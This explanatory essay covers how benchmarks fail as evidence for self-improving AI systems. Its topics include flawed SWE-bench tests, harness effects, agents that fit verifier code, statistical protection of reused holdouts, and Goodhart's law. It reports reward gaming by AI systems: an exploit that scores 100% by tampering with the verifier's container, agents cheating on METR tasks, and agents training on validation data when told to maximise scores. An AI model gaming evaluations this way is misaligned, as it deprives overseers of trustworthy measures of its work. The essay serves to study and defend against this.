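If the marking for a tenth of a benchmark's tasks rejects every correct solution, two systems that solve 60% and 70% of the sound tasks, and pass none of the faulty ones, score 54% and 63%. They keep their order, but both scores are too low. A system that solves every task correctly scores 90%, and a system can score higher only by giving incorrect solutions that the faulty marking accepts.

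SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, shows how hard such faults are to remove. Each task is a real problem from an open-source Python project, and unit tests decide whether a system's repair works. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically written verifiers, recounts the benchmark's history. When 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

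OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, so a repair could pass only if it was written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the task never mentions. The auditors had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even if the other 362 tasks were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

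OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail. But the research institute Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, also labels that benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

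Epoch AI has had the same trouble with FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier launched with 50 problems and has 43 in the corrected version. The harder a problem is, the fewer people can check its answer, so difficulty alone doesn't ensure quality.

A benchmark score can be invalid because of where the verifier runs. Zhang and colleagues mention an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The official verifiers ran their tests inside a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and relied on the output, so these benchmarks were not external by the definition used here.

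A developer can check a verifier before training on it. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues run each official verifier on a set of attempts whose quality they already know. The verifier must accept the reference solution, reject some of the bad attempts and give the same verdicts in three runs. They also delete one check from the verifier to see whether any verdict changes. If none does, the attempts cannot show whether that check works. People then examine every verdict that contradicts the expected one.

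Having a model write the verifier is cheaper, but the results are still uneven. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the official verdicts and 0 is chance, the verifiers that one system wrote scored 0.79 on a customer-service benchmark and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench.

### One model, several scores

Marking a test correctly doesn't establish exactly what system was tested. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments whose rules a system must work out for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

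Both figures can be correct, because they describe different systems. The standard harness treats all developers' models alike, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The 99.9% measures the model together with its developer's tools, so comparing it with a rival's score on the standard harness would credit the model for gains that came from the tools. Differences between harnesses are usually smaller than this. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which switching between competitive harnesses changed the pass rate by 4.9 to 7.2 points, about a third of the spread between models.

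If an agent rewrites its own harness, testing it in a standard harness would remove the improvements being measured. A fair comparison therefore has to specify the agent's budget and what it may change, and leave the rest to the agent.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how cheating was counted.

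Suppose that in 100 attempts at two-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly 45 times, cheats 20 times and fails 35 times. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success and 56% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. Its time horizon is therefore shorter than two hours by the first rule and longer by the other two. Leaving out the attempts with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is false if it cheats mostly where it cannot find an honest solution. Someone who wants the work done would count cheating as failure.

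### Criteria missing from the instruction

A verifier can work as its author intended and still test something other than the stated task. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares the instructions in simulated robot benchmarks with the code that decides success. One instruction tells the robot to stack a bowl on the front bowl, while the code requires the back one. A task called "shake bottle horizontally" counts as done once the robot has lifted the bottle. In a button-pressing task from RoboDojo, the paper's main benchmark, the code requires exactly two presses of the blue button between two groups of red presses, but the instruction omits this requirement.

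The benchmarks' criteria were written for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, which contain every required detail. A self-improving agent has only the instruction, so some developers let it read the criteria as well. Huang and colleagues tested what an agent learns from them. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot, and Claude Opus 5.5 revised a library of skills and notes for it between rounds of attempts. In one condition Claude saw only whether each attempt had succeeded, and in the other it also saw partial scores and the code that decides success. After five rounds of revision, the researchers tested each library on 20 new layouts of the same task.

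On the nine tasks where the code matched the instruction, reading the code made little difference, with 80.6% of attempts succeeding with it and 83.3% without. On the 16 tasks where the two differed, reading the code raised success from 27.8% to 51.6%. Huang and colleagues then rescored the same attempts on those 16 tasks, requiring only what the instruction specified. The agent whose learner had read the original code now succeeded 45.0% of the time and the other agent 47.2%, a difference within the noise. Only the scoring criteria had changed, so the whole lead came from what the original code happened to require.

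On ten of the tasks, they also let the learner read the new criteria. Its library then succeeded in 65.0% of attempts under the new criteria and 13.5% under the original ones.

Huang and colleagues wrote the replacement criteria themselves, and another team might have chosen different ones. The sample is also small, and the lead shrank by 25.9 points with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 54.4. Some of what the code reveals is useful knowledge about the task, but that knowledge belongs in the instruction, where every system can read it. A developer can test whether a gain is real in the same way, by changing the criteria while keeping them consistent with the instruction and measuring how much of the gain remains.

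### Can a finite test measure general ability?

A perfectly marked test is still a poor measure if its tasks are the wrong ones. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make this objection to benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general progress. The title comes from a children's book, which Raji and colleagues retell in a 2020 workshop version of the paper. Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. After seeing several rooms, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

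They argue that any benchmark is a limited collection that particular people assembled from a particular point of view. GLUE's (General Language Understanding Evaluation) creators chose its tasks after an informal survey of colleagues, and all of the tasks are in English. ImageNet's creators relied on English image searches, and Hindi searches would have produced very different pictures. Adding more items doesn't solve the problem, because the collection would still be limited.

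A poll of a thousand people can describe a country of millions, so a benchmark's finite size alone doesn't prevent it from measuring general intelligence. But the poll works because everyone knows who belongs to the population. Nobody has defined the population of tasks that call for general intelligence, or decided how much each task should count. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a collection of about seventy definitions of intelligence. He argues that people who disagree about whether current systems are intelligent are often judging different things, such as performance in one case and efficiency in another.

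The objection therefore defeats any claim that one score measures general ability. It does not apply to a claim about a stated range of work that someone could sample, such as fixing bugs in Python projects.

Claims about reasoning or legal skill fall in between. Freiesleben and Zezulka think tests of such abilities can be useful, but only with a theory that links the ability to what can be observed in a test. They concede that such a theory is hard to find for language models, which may not work the way human thought does.

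Even when a benchmark samples the right range of tasks, a model can score well by using a shortcut. Raji and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers shuffled the words of reading comprehension questions into nonsense. The models still answered correctly, so they could not have been relying on what the questions meant. Those models are long out of date, but researchers can still check a benchmark this way, by removing something the intended ability needs and seeing whether the score falls.

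Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of teenagers in 4,242 families had turned out, using 12,942 recorded features. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the data may have been too few or the wrong kind, so the low scores don't establish that lives are unpredictable. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found recording errors and influences that the survey had not covered, such as one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Similarly, when a self-learning system stops improving on a benchmark, the cause may be a limit of the system, its data or the marking.

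### The four-step test in *The Evaluation Trap*

The audits above found faults in benchmarks that people were already using. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, proposes to start from the claim and work out the test before anyone builds it:

1. Specify the ability that a system is supposed to have.
2. Extract the theory behind the claim, meaning what it assumes the ability consists of.
3. Derive what a system and its surroundings must be like if that theory is right.
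4. Check whether the proposed test can separate a system that has the ability from one that gets the same score by simpler means.

A benchmark fails the fourth step if a system can pass without the required mechanism, or if the results cannot single out a system that has it. Kalaitzidis thinks researchers who skip these steps fall into the trap named in the title. They build systems to do well on the benchmark, then come to define the ability as whatever the benchmark detects, after which no score can show what is missing.

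He tries the procedure on a proposal for self-learning systems by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. They criticize current AI systems for learning almost nothing after deployment, and propose a design in which one part learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third decides when to use each. They would judge the system mainly by comparing it with people on how many trials it needs to learn a new task and how many hours of exposure to language it needs to reach a child's level.

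In step one, the claim is that the system learns from the world without people managing its training. In step two, Kalaitzidis takes up theories of learning that the proposal draws on, including cybernetics, which treats learning as the correction of errors through feedback. It follows, in step three, that the system's actions must change its surroundings and the response must change what it does next, in real time. In step four, the proposed tests fail, in his view, because they record only how fast the system reaches a result. A system that was fast because of an enormous amount of earlier training could do as well as one that was learning on the spot.

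His main remedy is to cut off the feedback while the system is learning. If it improves just as fast without any response from its surroundings, it was not learning from them. He also suggests changing the task and its setting in ways that earlier training could not have prepared the system for, and comparing a system that chooses its own data with one whose data someone else controls.

The feedback test is useful for any self-learning system because it separates learning from recall. Other parts of the audit are too demanding. Someone who buys a code-repair agent may not care which mechanism it uses, as long as the repairs keep working. Kalaitzidis also judges the proposal by theories in which, as he describes them, competence can't be separated from its setting, so probably no benchmark for a self-contained agent could satisfy them.

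He reports no experiment and describes the criteria the procedure produces as candidates that still need testing. He says people should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well.

### Do consequences count?

Acting on a score takes more justification than showing that it measures an ability well. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, add three conditions for using scores in a decision: the rule for acting on them has to reflect the real costs and benefits, treat different groups fairly, and avoid harmful side effects that another rule would not have. For example, an energy company that picks a weather model by its benchmark score needs to know which forecasting errors would leave it short of power, and it can't learn that from an average error.

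Researchers have long disputed whether such matters belong to validity itself. Samuel Messick, an American psychologist, argued in his 1989 chapter *Validity* that they do. For him, validity was a judgement about how people interpret and use scores, and the social consequences of that use were part of the evidence. He held that a bad outcome counted against a test only if it arose because the test left out part of the ability it was meant to measure or rewarded something irrelevant to it. Suppose a company selects a customer-service agent by the number of cases it closes, and the agent turns out to hurry confused callers off the line. The harm is evidence that the test left out part of good service.

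In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended a narrower view, that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. On this view, using a thermometer's readings for a bad purpose is an ethical problem and doesn't make the thermometer less valid. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two positions as compatible, because one explains what validity is and the other explains how to argue for it. They insist on weighing consequences, but they judge the interpretation of a score separately from its uses, so an interpretation can be sound even when some uses of it are unjustified.

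For a finished system, much of the dispute is over the word "validity", since a careful evaluator would look into the harm either way. The dispute has more substance for self-learning systems, because training on a score changes the system that produces it. High scores that came from correct answers before training may come from a trick afterwards. Using the test would then have made it invalid, even by Borsboom's definition. Evidence gathered before training cannot rule this out, so the developer has to check again afterwards.

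### When a ranking is enough

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but argues that they worked because researchers needed them mainly for ranking models. Popular models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection matched to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Another group rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original method, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the order of the models stayed the same.

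Hardt himself explains why this may not last. Language models train on much of the internet, and one may have seen more material that resembles the test than another. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem. If model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, A has the better average rank when only these two are compared. But if two weak models are added that come last on the first two tasks and land between B and A on the third, A's ranks are 1, 1 and 4, while B's are 2, 2 and 1. B now has the better average rank, although neither A nor B has changed.

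Differences between the top scores may also be luck. When researchers redrew the test sample for the Fragile Families Challenge, the winner for predicting school grades changed in more than half of the draws.

Self-learning systems give a further reason to doubt rankings. The ImageNet comparisons involved designs by many different people, whereas the candidates in a self-improvement run may differ mainly in how well they exploit the test. In the robot experiment, a lead of almost 24 points disappeared when the criteria changed. The historical record therefore gives only weak support for trusting a ranking among candidates that have all trained on the benchmark.

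Critics and defenders of benchmarks often have different uses in mind. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, compares a benchmark that guides research to a compass, which only has to point the right way. A benchmark used as a certificate has to show that a product is good enough, so the level of the score matters. A bad compass wastes a research team's own training cycle, whereas a bad certificate lets a faulty system reach people who had no part in the test. A regulator often cannot run a pilot first, as a company can before relying on a product, and developers optimise for whatever standard the regulator writes down.

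Koyejo regards errors during development as recoverable. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary research but less safe when each version of a system writes the next, because the developer can undo a wrong choice only if another test reveals it.

### What each use requires

The evidence a benchmark needs depends on which of its four uses a developer has in mind:

- For a training reward, the verifier should accept correct solutions in unfamiliar forms, reject known exploits and require what the instruction asks. After training, the gain should survive a change to other criteria that are equally faithful to the instruction.
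- For choosing between candidates, the order should hold on fresh tasks and under other reasonable scoring rules, and the winner's margin should be larger than the noise.
- For a deployment standard, the developer needs a known rate of marking errors, tasks drawn from the setting in which people will use the system, and evidence that scores predict results there. The pass mark should reflect the cost of mistakes to the people who would bear them.
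- For a published score, readers need the benchmark's version and known faults, the harness, the budget, the margin of error and the rule for counting cheating. The claim should go no further than the range of tasks from which the sample came.

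## How repeated use weakens a benchmark

A benchmark can meet all these requirements at first and still give poor evidence a month later, even if nobody has changed an item or leaked an answer. Each time a self-improving system tests a candidate on it, the result influences what the system tries next. Later candidates come to fit the chance features of this sample of tasks, so their scores overstate how well they would do on other tasks.

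### Luck, repetition and reuse

Sun and colleagues trace false improvements to three sources: choosing the luckiest of several candidates, testing many times, and adaptive reuse.

Suppose a system proposes eight candidates that are exactly as good as the current version. The benchmark has 2,000 items, and each candidate gets a different result from the current version on 10% of them. The standard error of each measured gain is then about 0.7 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the eight will on average appear to be about one percentage point better than the current version. A system that always keeps the top scorer will count that gain as progress.

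Errors accumulate over repeated tests even when each round has only one candidate. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a worthless change, the chance of at least one such error in 20 rounds is 64%.

The standard statistical remedy for both problems is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. If 200 rounds have eight candidates each, there are 1,600 tests, so an overall error rate of 5% leaves about 0.003% for each. But Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that such corrections assume the candidates are chosen independently of the test data.

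Adaptive reuse breaks that assumption. It means using a test's results to shape new candidates, then testing those candidates on the same items. Imagine a test of 1,000 yes/no questions with secret answers, and a program that has no information about the subject. The program submits 100 answer sheets filled in by coin toss and receives only each sheet's score. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so nearly all 100 sheets would now score slightly above half. Then it fills in one last sheet with the majority answer to each question from those 100 sheets. That sheet will score about 60%, although the program would still average 50% on new questions.

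A Bonferroni correction for 101 tests doesn't catch this. It requires a score about 3.3 standard errors above chance, and the last sheet is more than six above. The correction allows for one very lucky guess among 101, but the program built the last sheet from what the scores revealed about the answers. Keeping the questions secret didn't prevent this either. It can happen without any intent to cheat, since any search that keeps high-scoring candidates and combines them into new ones works in much the same way.

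### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Statisticians and computer scientists studied this problem before self-improving agents made it pressing. Dwork and colleagues focused on the holdout set, the data an analyst sets aside to check conclusions drawn from the rest. Analysts are supposed to use it once, but in practice they reuse it repeatedly.

Their method, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the training data freely but allows access to the holdout set only through a program. To check a result, such as a model's error rate, the analyst submits it to the program, which compares its average on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the averages are close, the program returns only a confirmation. If they differ, meaning the analyst has overfitted the training data, it returns the holdout average with noise added. The noise is based on differential privacy, a technique that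 limits how much any single record can affect an output. The number of results the analyst can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n².

Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument based on counting. If everything an analyst has learned from the holdout set fits into k bits, it can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next analyses. If each of these would mislead with probability β when chosen in advance, the probability that at least one misleads is at most 2ᵏβ. Ten yes/no answers therefore multiply the risk by up to 1,024, while ten scores with many decimal places could multiply it by far more.

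Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied similar reasoning to machine learning competitions. They noted that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. If a new score beats the previous best by at least a margin η, their leaderboard publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, it can publish only about 100 improvements, however many submissions arrive.

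For k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's worst-case error is on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). The competition platform Kaggle published a score for every submission and relied mainly on limiting how often people could submit, a method whose worst-case error grows with √k. Blum and Hardt attacked both leaderboards with submissions designed to inflate the scores. The accuracy of Kaggle's leaderboard fell quickly, while the Ladder's hardly changed. But with real submissions from a Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting and no statistically significant difference between the two leaderboards.

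The simplest version of the Ladder keeps one record for each participant, so people can weaken it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company would have the same problem if it tested a hundred agents on the same items, kept a separate record for each, and let them share their results.

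### REUSE, step by step

Sun and colleagues extend the counting argument to self-improving systems with a procedure named REUSE. For a chosen error level α, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − α that every change promoted during the whole run improves true performance, V. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, the developer draws n tasks from the full range of work, Q, and keeps them out of development.
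2. In each round, the system proposes K candidates. It can use separate development data and the record of earlier promotions, but nothing else about the n tasks.
3. REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the same n tasks and looks only at those where their results differ. Let n₊ be the number that only the candidate passes, and n₋ the number that only the current system passes. REUSE calculates the probability of getting at least n₊ heads in n₊ + n₋ tosses of a fair coin.
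4. A candidate passes if this probability is no more than half the error budget for that comparison. If several pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The other half of the budget pays for a lower bound on the size of the gain.
5. The system learns only which candidate REUSE promoted, if any.

The budget in step 4 accounts for adaptive reuse. Suppose that p promotions have occurred before round t. They could have fallen in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates, which makes $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. The budget for one comparison is

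$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The system gets no information about the n tasks except the promotion decisions, so each possible history of decisions determines the next candidates. REUSE can therefore treat the candidates under each history as fixed before the run, and it divides the error among all of them, including those in histories that never happen. The extra factor of K covers the choice among candidates in the current round, and the terms in t and p keep the total error within α however long the run lasts. REUSE accounts for every comparison that could have arisen, whereas a Bonferroni correction accounts only for those in one planned run, 1,600 in the earlier example.

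A smaller budget demands stronger evidence. If d is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the current system differ, the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

With an overall error of 0.05, eight candidates a round, 10,000 items and 10% disagreement, the error budget for each comparison in round 1 is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 8), or about 0.0016, and the smallest detectable gain is 1.2 percentage points. By round 50, after three promotions, there are 18,424 ways to place the promotions and 8³ ways to choose the winners, which gives 9.4 million possible histories. The error budget for each comparison falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the smallest detectable gain rises to 2.6 points.

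The gain only about doubles because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. With 2,000 items, though, the requirement in round 50 is 5.7 points. The two systems would differ on about 200 items, and the candidate would have to win roughly 157 of them. This is hard to meet late in a run, when a system has usually made the easy improvements and the remaining ones are small.

Sun and colleagues show that, for a broad class of promotion rules, the bar has to rise at about this rate. If it rises much more slowly, a system that sees only promotion decisions can almost certainly get a worthless change approved. The system attaches a random variation, which has no effect on true performance, to a small real improvement. If the change is promoted, the system learns that the variation happens to suit the test items. After collecting enough of these variations, it submits them together without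 any real improvement, and they pass. The proof uses graded scores and doesn't cover every rule for pass/fail tests, but it shows that even yes/no decisions can reveal enough about the test items to make results misleading. The sealed audit by Guo and colleagues, which also returns only accept or reject, therefore needs a similar allowance if the run is long.

The usefulness of REUSE's guarantee also depends on the scoring rule. If a benchmark accepts programs that just print the expected output, REUSE can correctly certify that a new version passes more tasks, even if it does so by printing more answers.

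### False promotions in 200 rounds

Sun and colleagues tested the procedure in their experiment on forest types. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each promotion method 30 times with each size of test set and counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives false promotions out of all promotions over the 30 runs, and the average final gain in percentage points.

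| Promotion method | False, 2,000 items | Final gain | False, 10,000 items | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni correction | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

When the system simply kept the best scorer, nearly a fifth of the promotions were false, and using five times as many items barely reduced the number of false ones. But the final gains were almost the same as with REUSE. The worst false promotion with 2,000 items lowered performance by 0.89 points, and later improvements more than made up for such losses. False promotions would matter more if a developer could not accept even a temporary loss or had to vouch for every change.

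The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for adaptive reuse, yet it produced no false promotions. So the experiment doesn't show that adaptive reuse caused any of the errors. Luck in selection and repeated testing may explain most of them.

Much of REUSE's advantage over the Bonferroni correction seems to come from testing less often. It first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and tested only promising ones on the reused items, about four times per run in follow-up experiments. If development data narrow the choice to a single candidate, K is 1, and only rounds that use the reused items count towards t. With 2,000 items and 10% disagreement, a fourth test that follows two promotions then requires a gain of 3.2 points, compared with 5.7. A variant that tested one candidate every round made only about one promotion per run with 2,000 items.

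The final test still mattered when the screening was poor. In another ten runs, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and lowered the standard for submission. REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that were not real improvements. Without its test, the same search made six false promotions.

A developer can also use the protected items to support a claim about total progress. REUSE compared the final system directly with the first one and certified an average gain of at least 3.1 points with 2,000 items and 5.3 points with 10,000. The gains on the separate examples were about seven points. The certified figures are conservative but remain valid after 200 rounds of search.

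All these results come from one classification task on tabular data, and the small model could choose only among settings for two kinds of classifier. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent that rewrites its own code would make false promotions. Sun and colleagues suggest trying coding and further training of language models next.

### Why overfitting is often mild

Two studies from 2019 found less overfitting from repeated use of benchmarks than worst-case theory suggests. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public rankings with final rankings on separate data in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little substantial overfitting.

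Before these studies appeared, Blum and Hardt suggested one explanation, which is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder, even if the leaderboard publishes every score. Another explanation is that competing models make much the same predictions, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer distinct tests.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a third explanation, that good strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had an AI agent, running on a Claude Opus model, search for good models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. The agent had a training set and could submit models for scoring on a validation set, but could not see the validation examples. Another agent then summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (short pieces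 of text), and a new agent tried to reproduce the result using only this summary and the training data.

The new agents came within 5% of the original performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. One plan for training a language model, with about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, still worked when compressed to 16 tokens and failed only at eight. A message that short can hold few chance features of the validation set, which suggests that the original agent had found strategies that work generally.

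Bertran and colleagues also replaced the scores with one bit per submission, showing the agent only whether it had beaten its previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well on separate data as agents that saw full scores. With a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements, at most about 14 million different records are possible up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, this cap on the number of records guarantees that the measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of the true figure. The actual gaps on the classification tasks were at most 1.9 points.

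These results are consistent with the false promotions in the forest experiment. With 2,000 items, the reused test overstated the total gain of the best-of-eight method by only 0.43 points out of about seven. A benchmark can therefore measure the total gain of a run nearly correctly even when a fifth of the steps accepted along the way were worthless. That is good enough for choosing a final system, but a developer who wants to know which changes helped needs stricter tests.

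The reassuring result came from agents that Bertran and colleagues had told to "Try a range of approaches." When the researchers instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. For several tasks, the researchers had also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. In all 38 cases, new agents working from a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the inflated result. They also fell short at six of the other 64 checkpoints. Developers could use the same test to check a suspicious gain.

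Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, question whether the evidence from single-score leaderboards applies to benchmarks with several criteria. Suppose three agents have error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each agent is the best for some weighting of the two tasks. If users can choose their own weights, many more submissions count as a new best, and each new best reveals information about the test items. In the worst case, the number of items needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For k submissions, it grows only with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but reaches the order of √k with only about log k criteria.

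They then attacked four language-model benchmarks with a method like the one in the coin-toss example. Thousands of random rules each sent every question to one of two existing models, and a majority vote among the successful rules produced a final rule. The final rule counted as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused items but not on separate ones. This happened in 95.2% of trials when the leaderboard showed the task scores of every rule that no earlier rule had matched or beaten on every task. When the leaderboard showed only new records for a single overall score, it happened in 48.5% of trials on average, with a range of 0.8% to 76% between benchmarks.

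These attacks were deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem, but an automated system can make that many submissions without anyone intending an attack. Developers often want to judge such a system on cost and safety as well as ability. Restricting the comparisons a benchmark supports may reduce the number of items it needs, but some users will then be unable to compare systems on what matters to them.

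### The price of secrecy and of fresh items

Withholding scores seems to do the learner little harm. The agents that received one bit did as well as the others, and in the Atari experiments most models did worse when they were given their audit scores. But without scores, the developer also can't find out why a candidate failed. Sun and colleagues made up for this by using the development data to give the proposing model its error rates on 14 parts of the problem. A developer who wants a secret test therefore usually also needs an open one of similar quality.

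Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Auditors read SWE-bench's tasks and tests and found that the tests rejected correct repairs. If a hidden benchmark has the same fault, the developer sees only rejections, which look like failures of the system. Whoever keeps the items can let an independent auditor inspect them in confidence, or publish them once they are no longer in use. But a fault found only after publication has already affected the decisions based on the benchmark's results.

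Replacing the items removes the dependence on earlier results. LiveBench, one of the benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked, regularly adds new questions to limit contamination. But using new items in every round requires a great many of them. Suppose the 10,000 items in the worked example were split into 50 batches of 200, one for each round, and the 5% error were divided evenly among the 400 comparisons. A candidate would differ from the current system on about 20 items in its batch and would have to win at least 19 of them, a gain of nine points. Each batch would need about 3,000 items, or about 150,000 in all, to detect the 2.6-point gain that REUSE can detect in round 50.

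Someone also has to write and check the new items, and errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems show how difficult that can be. New items may also change scores. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points even though the researchers had followed the original method, so a fixed pass mark would have become much harder to reach. Comparing two systems is easier because both can take the new test, but a developer who wants to continue a published series of scores has to rerun the older systems.

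A developer can make each set of protected items last longer by doing most of the search on open data and testing only candidates that already look better on the protected items. Four such tests in 200 rounds reveal far less about the items than a test in every round.

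## How the choice of benchmark changes behaviour

Keeping a benchmark's items secret limits overfitting, but it doesn't change what the scoring rule rewards. A system that trains on the benchmark will do more of whatever earns points, which can include behaviour the rule's author never considered.

### From a score to a habit

Training makes high-scoring attempts more common and selection keeps high-scoring versions, whatever the reason for the high scores. A habit that happens to accompany high scores can therefore spread along with the skill that produced them.

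*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model answers a question well 49% of the time, in a mediocre way 49% of the time and poorly 2% of the time. The true qualities of these answers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is a weighted average of true quality (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%) that the poor answer has a lot of. The poor answer therefore gets the highest reward, 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good answer and 0.48 for the mediocre one.

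A developer who checked this reward on the model's ordinary output would probably approve of it, since good answers earn more than mediocre ones and the poor one hardly ever appears. Suppose the developer then samples several answers each time and keeps the one with the highest reward:

| Answers sampled | Average reward of the answer kept | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
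| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four samples, the poor answer has only an 8% chance of appearing, so selection mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. With 100 samples, the chance is 87%, and selection picks the poor answer whenever it appears. If the developer trains the model on the selected answers, the model will usually give the poor one. This does not settle whether the model would also come to pursue the reward as a goal.

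### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal.

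Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure, which favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. The team will probably be better than average, but by less than its height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the usual relationship between measured wind speed and damage fails in a severe storm. The reward in the example above failed similarly, because it was a good guide to the usual answers but not to the rare top-scoring one.

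Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by changing them directly, without teaching the pupils anything.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. According to a story that may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

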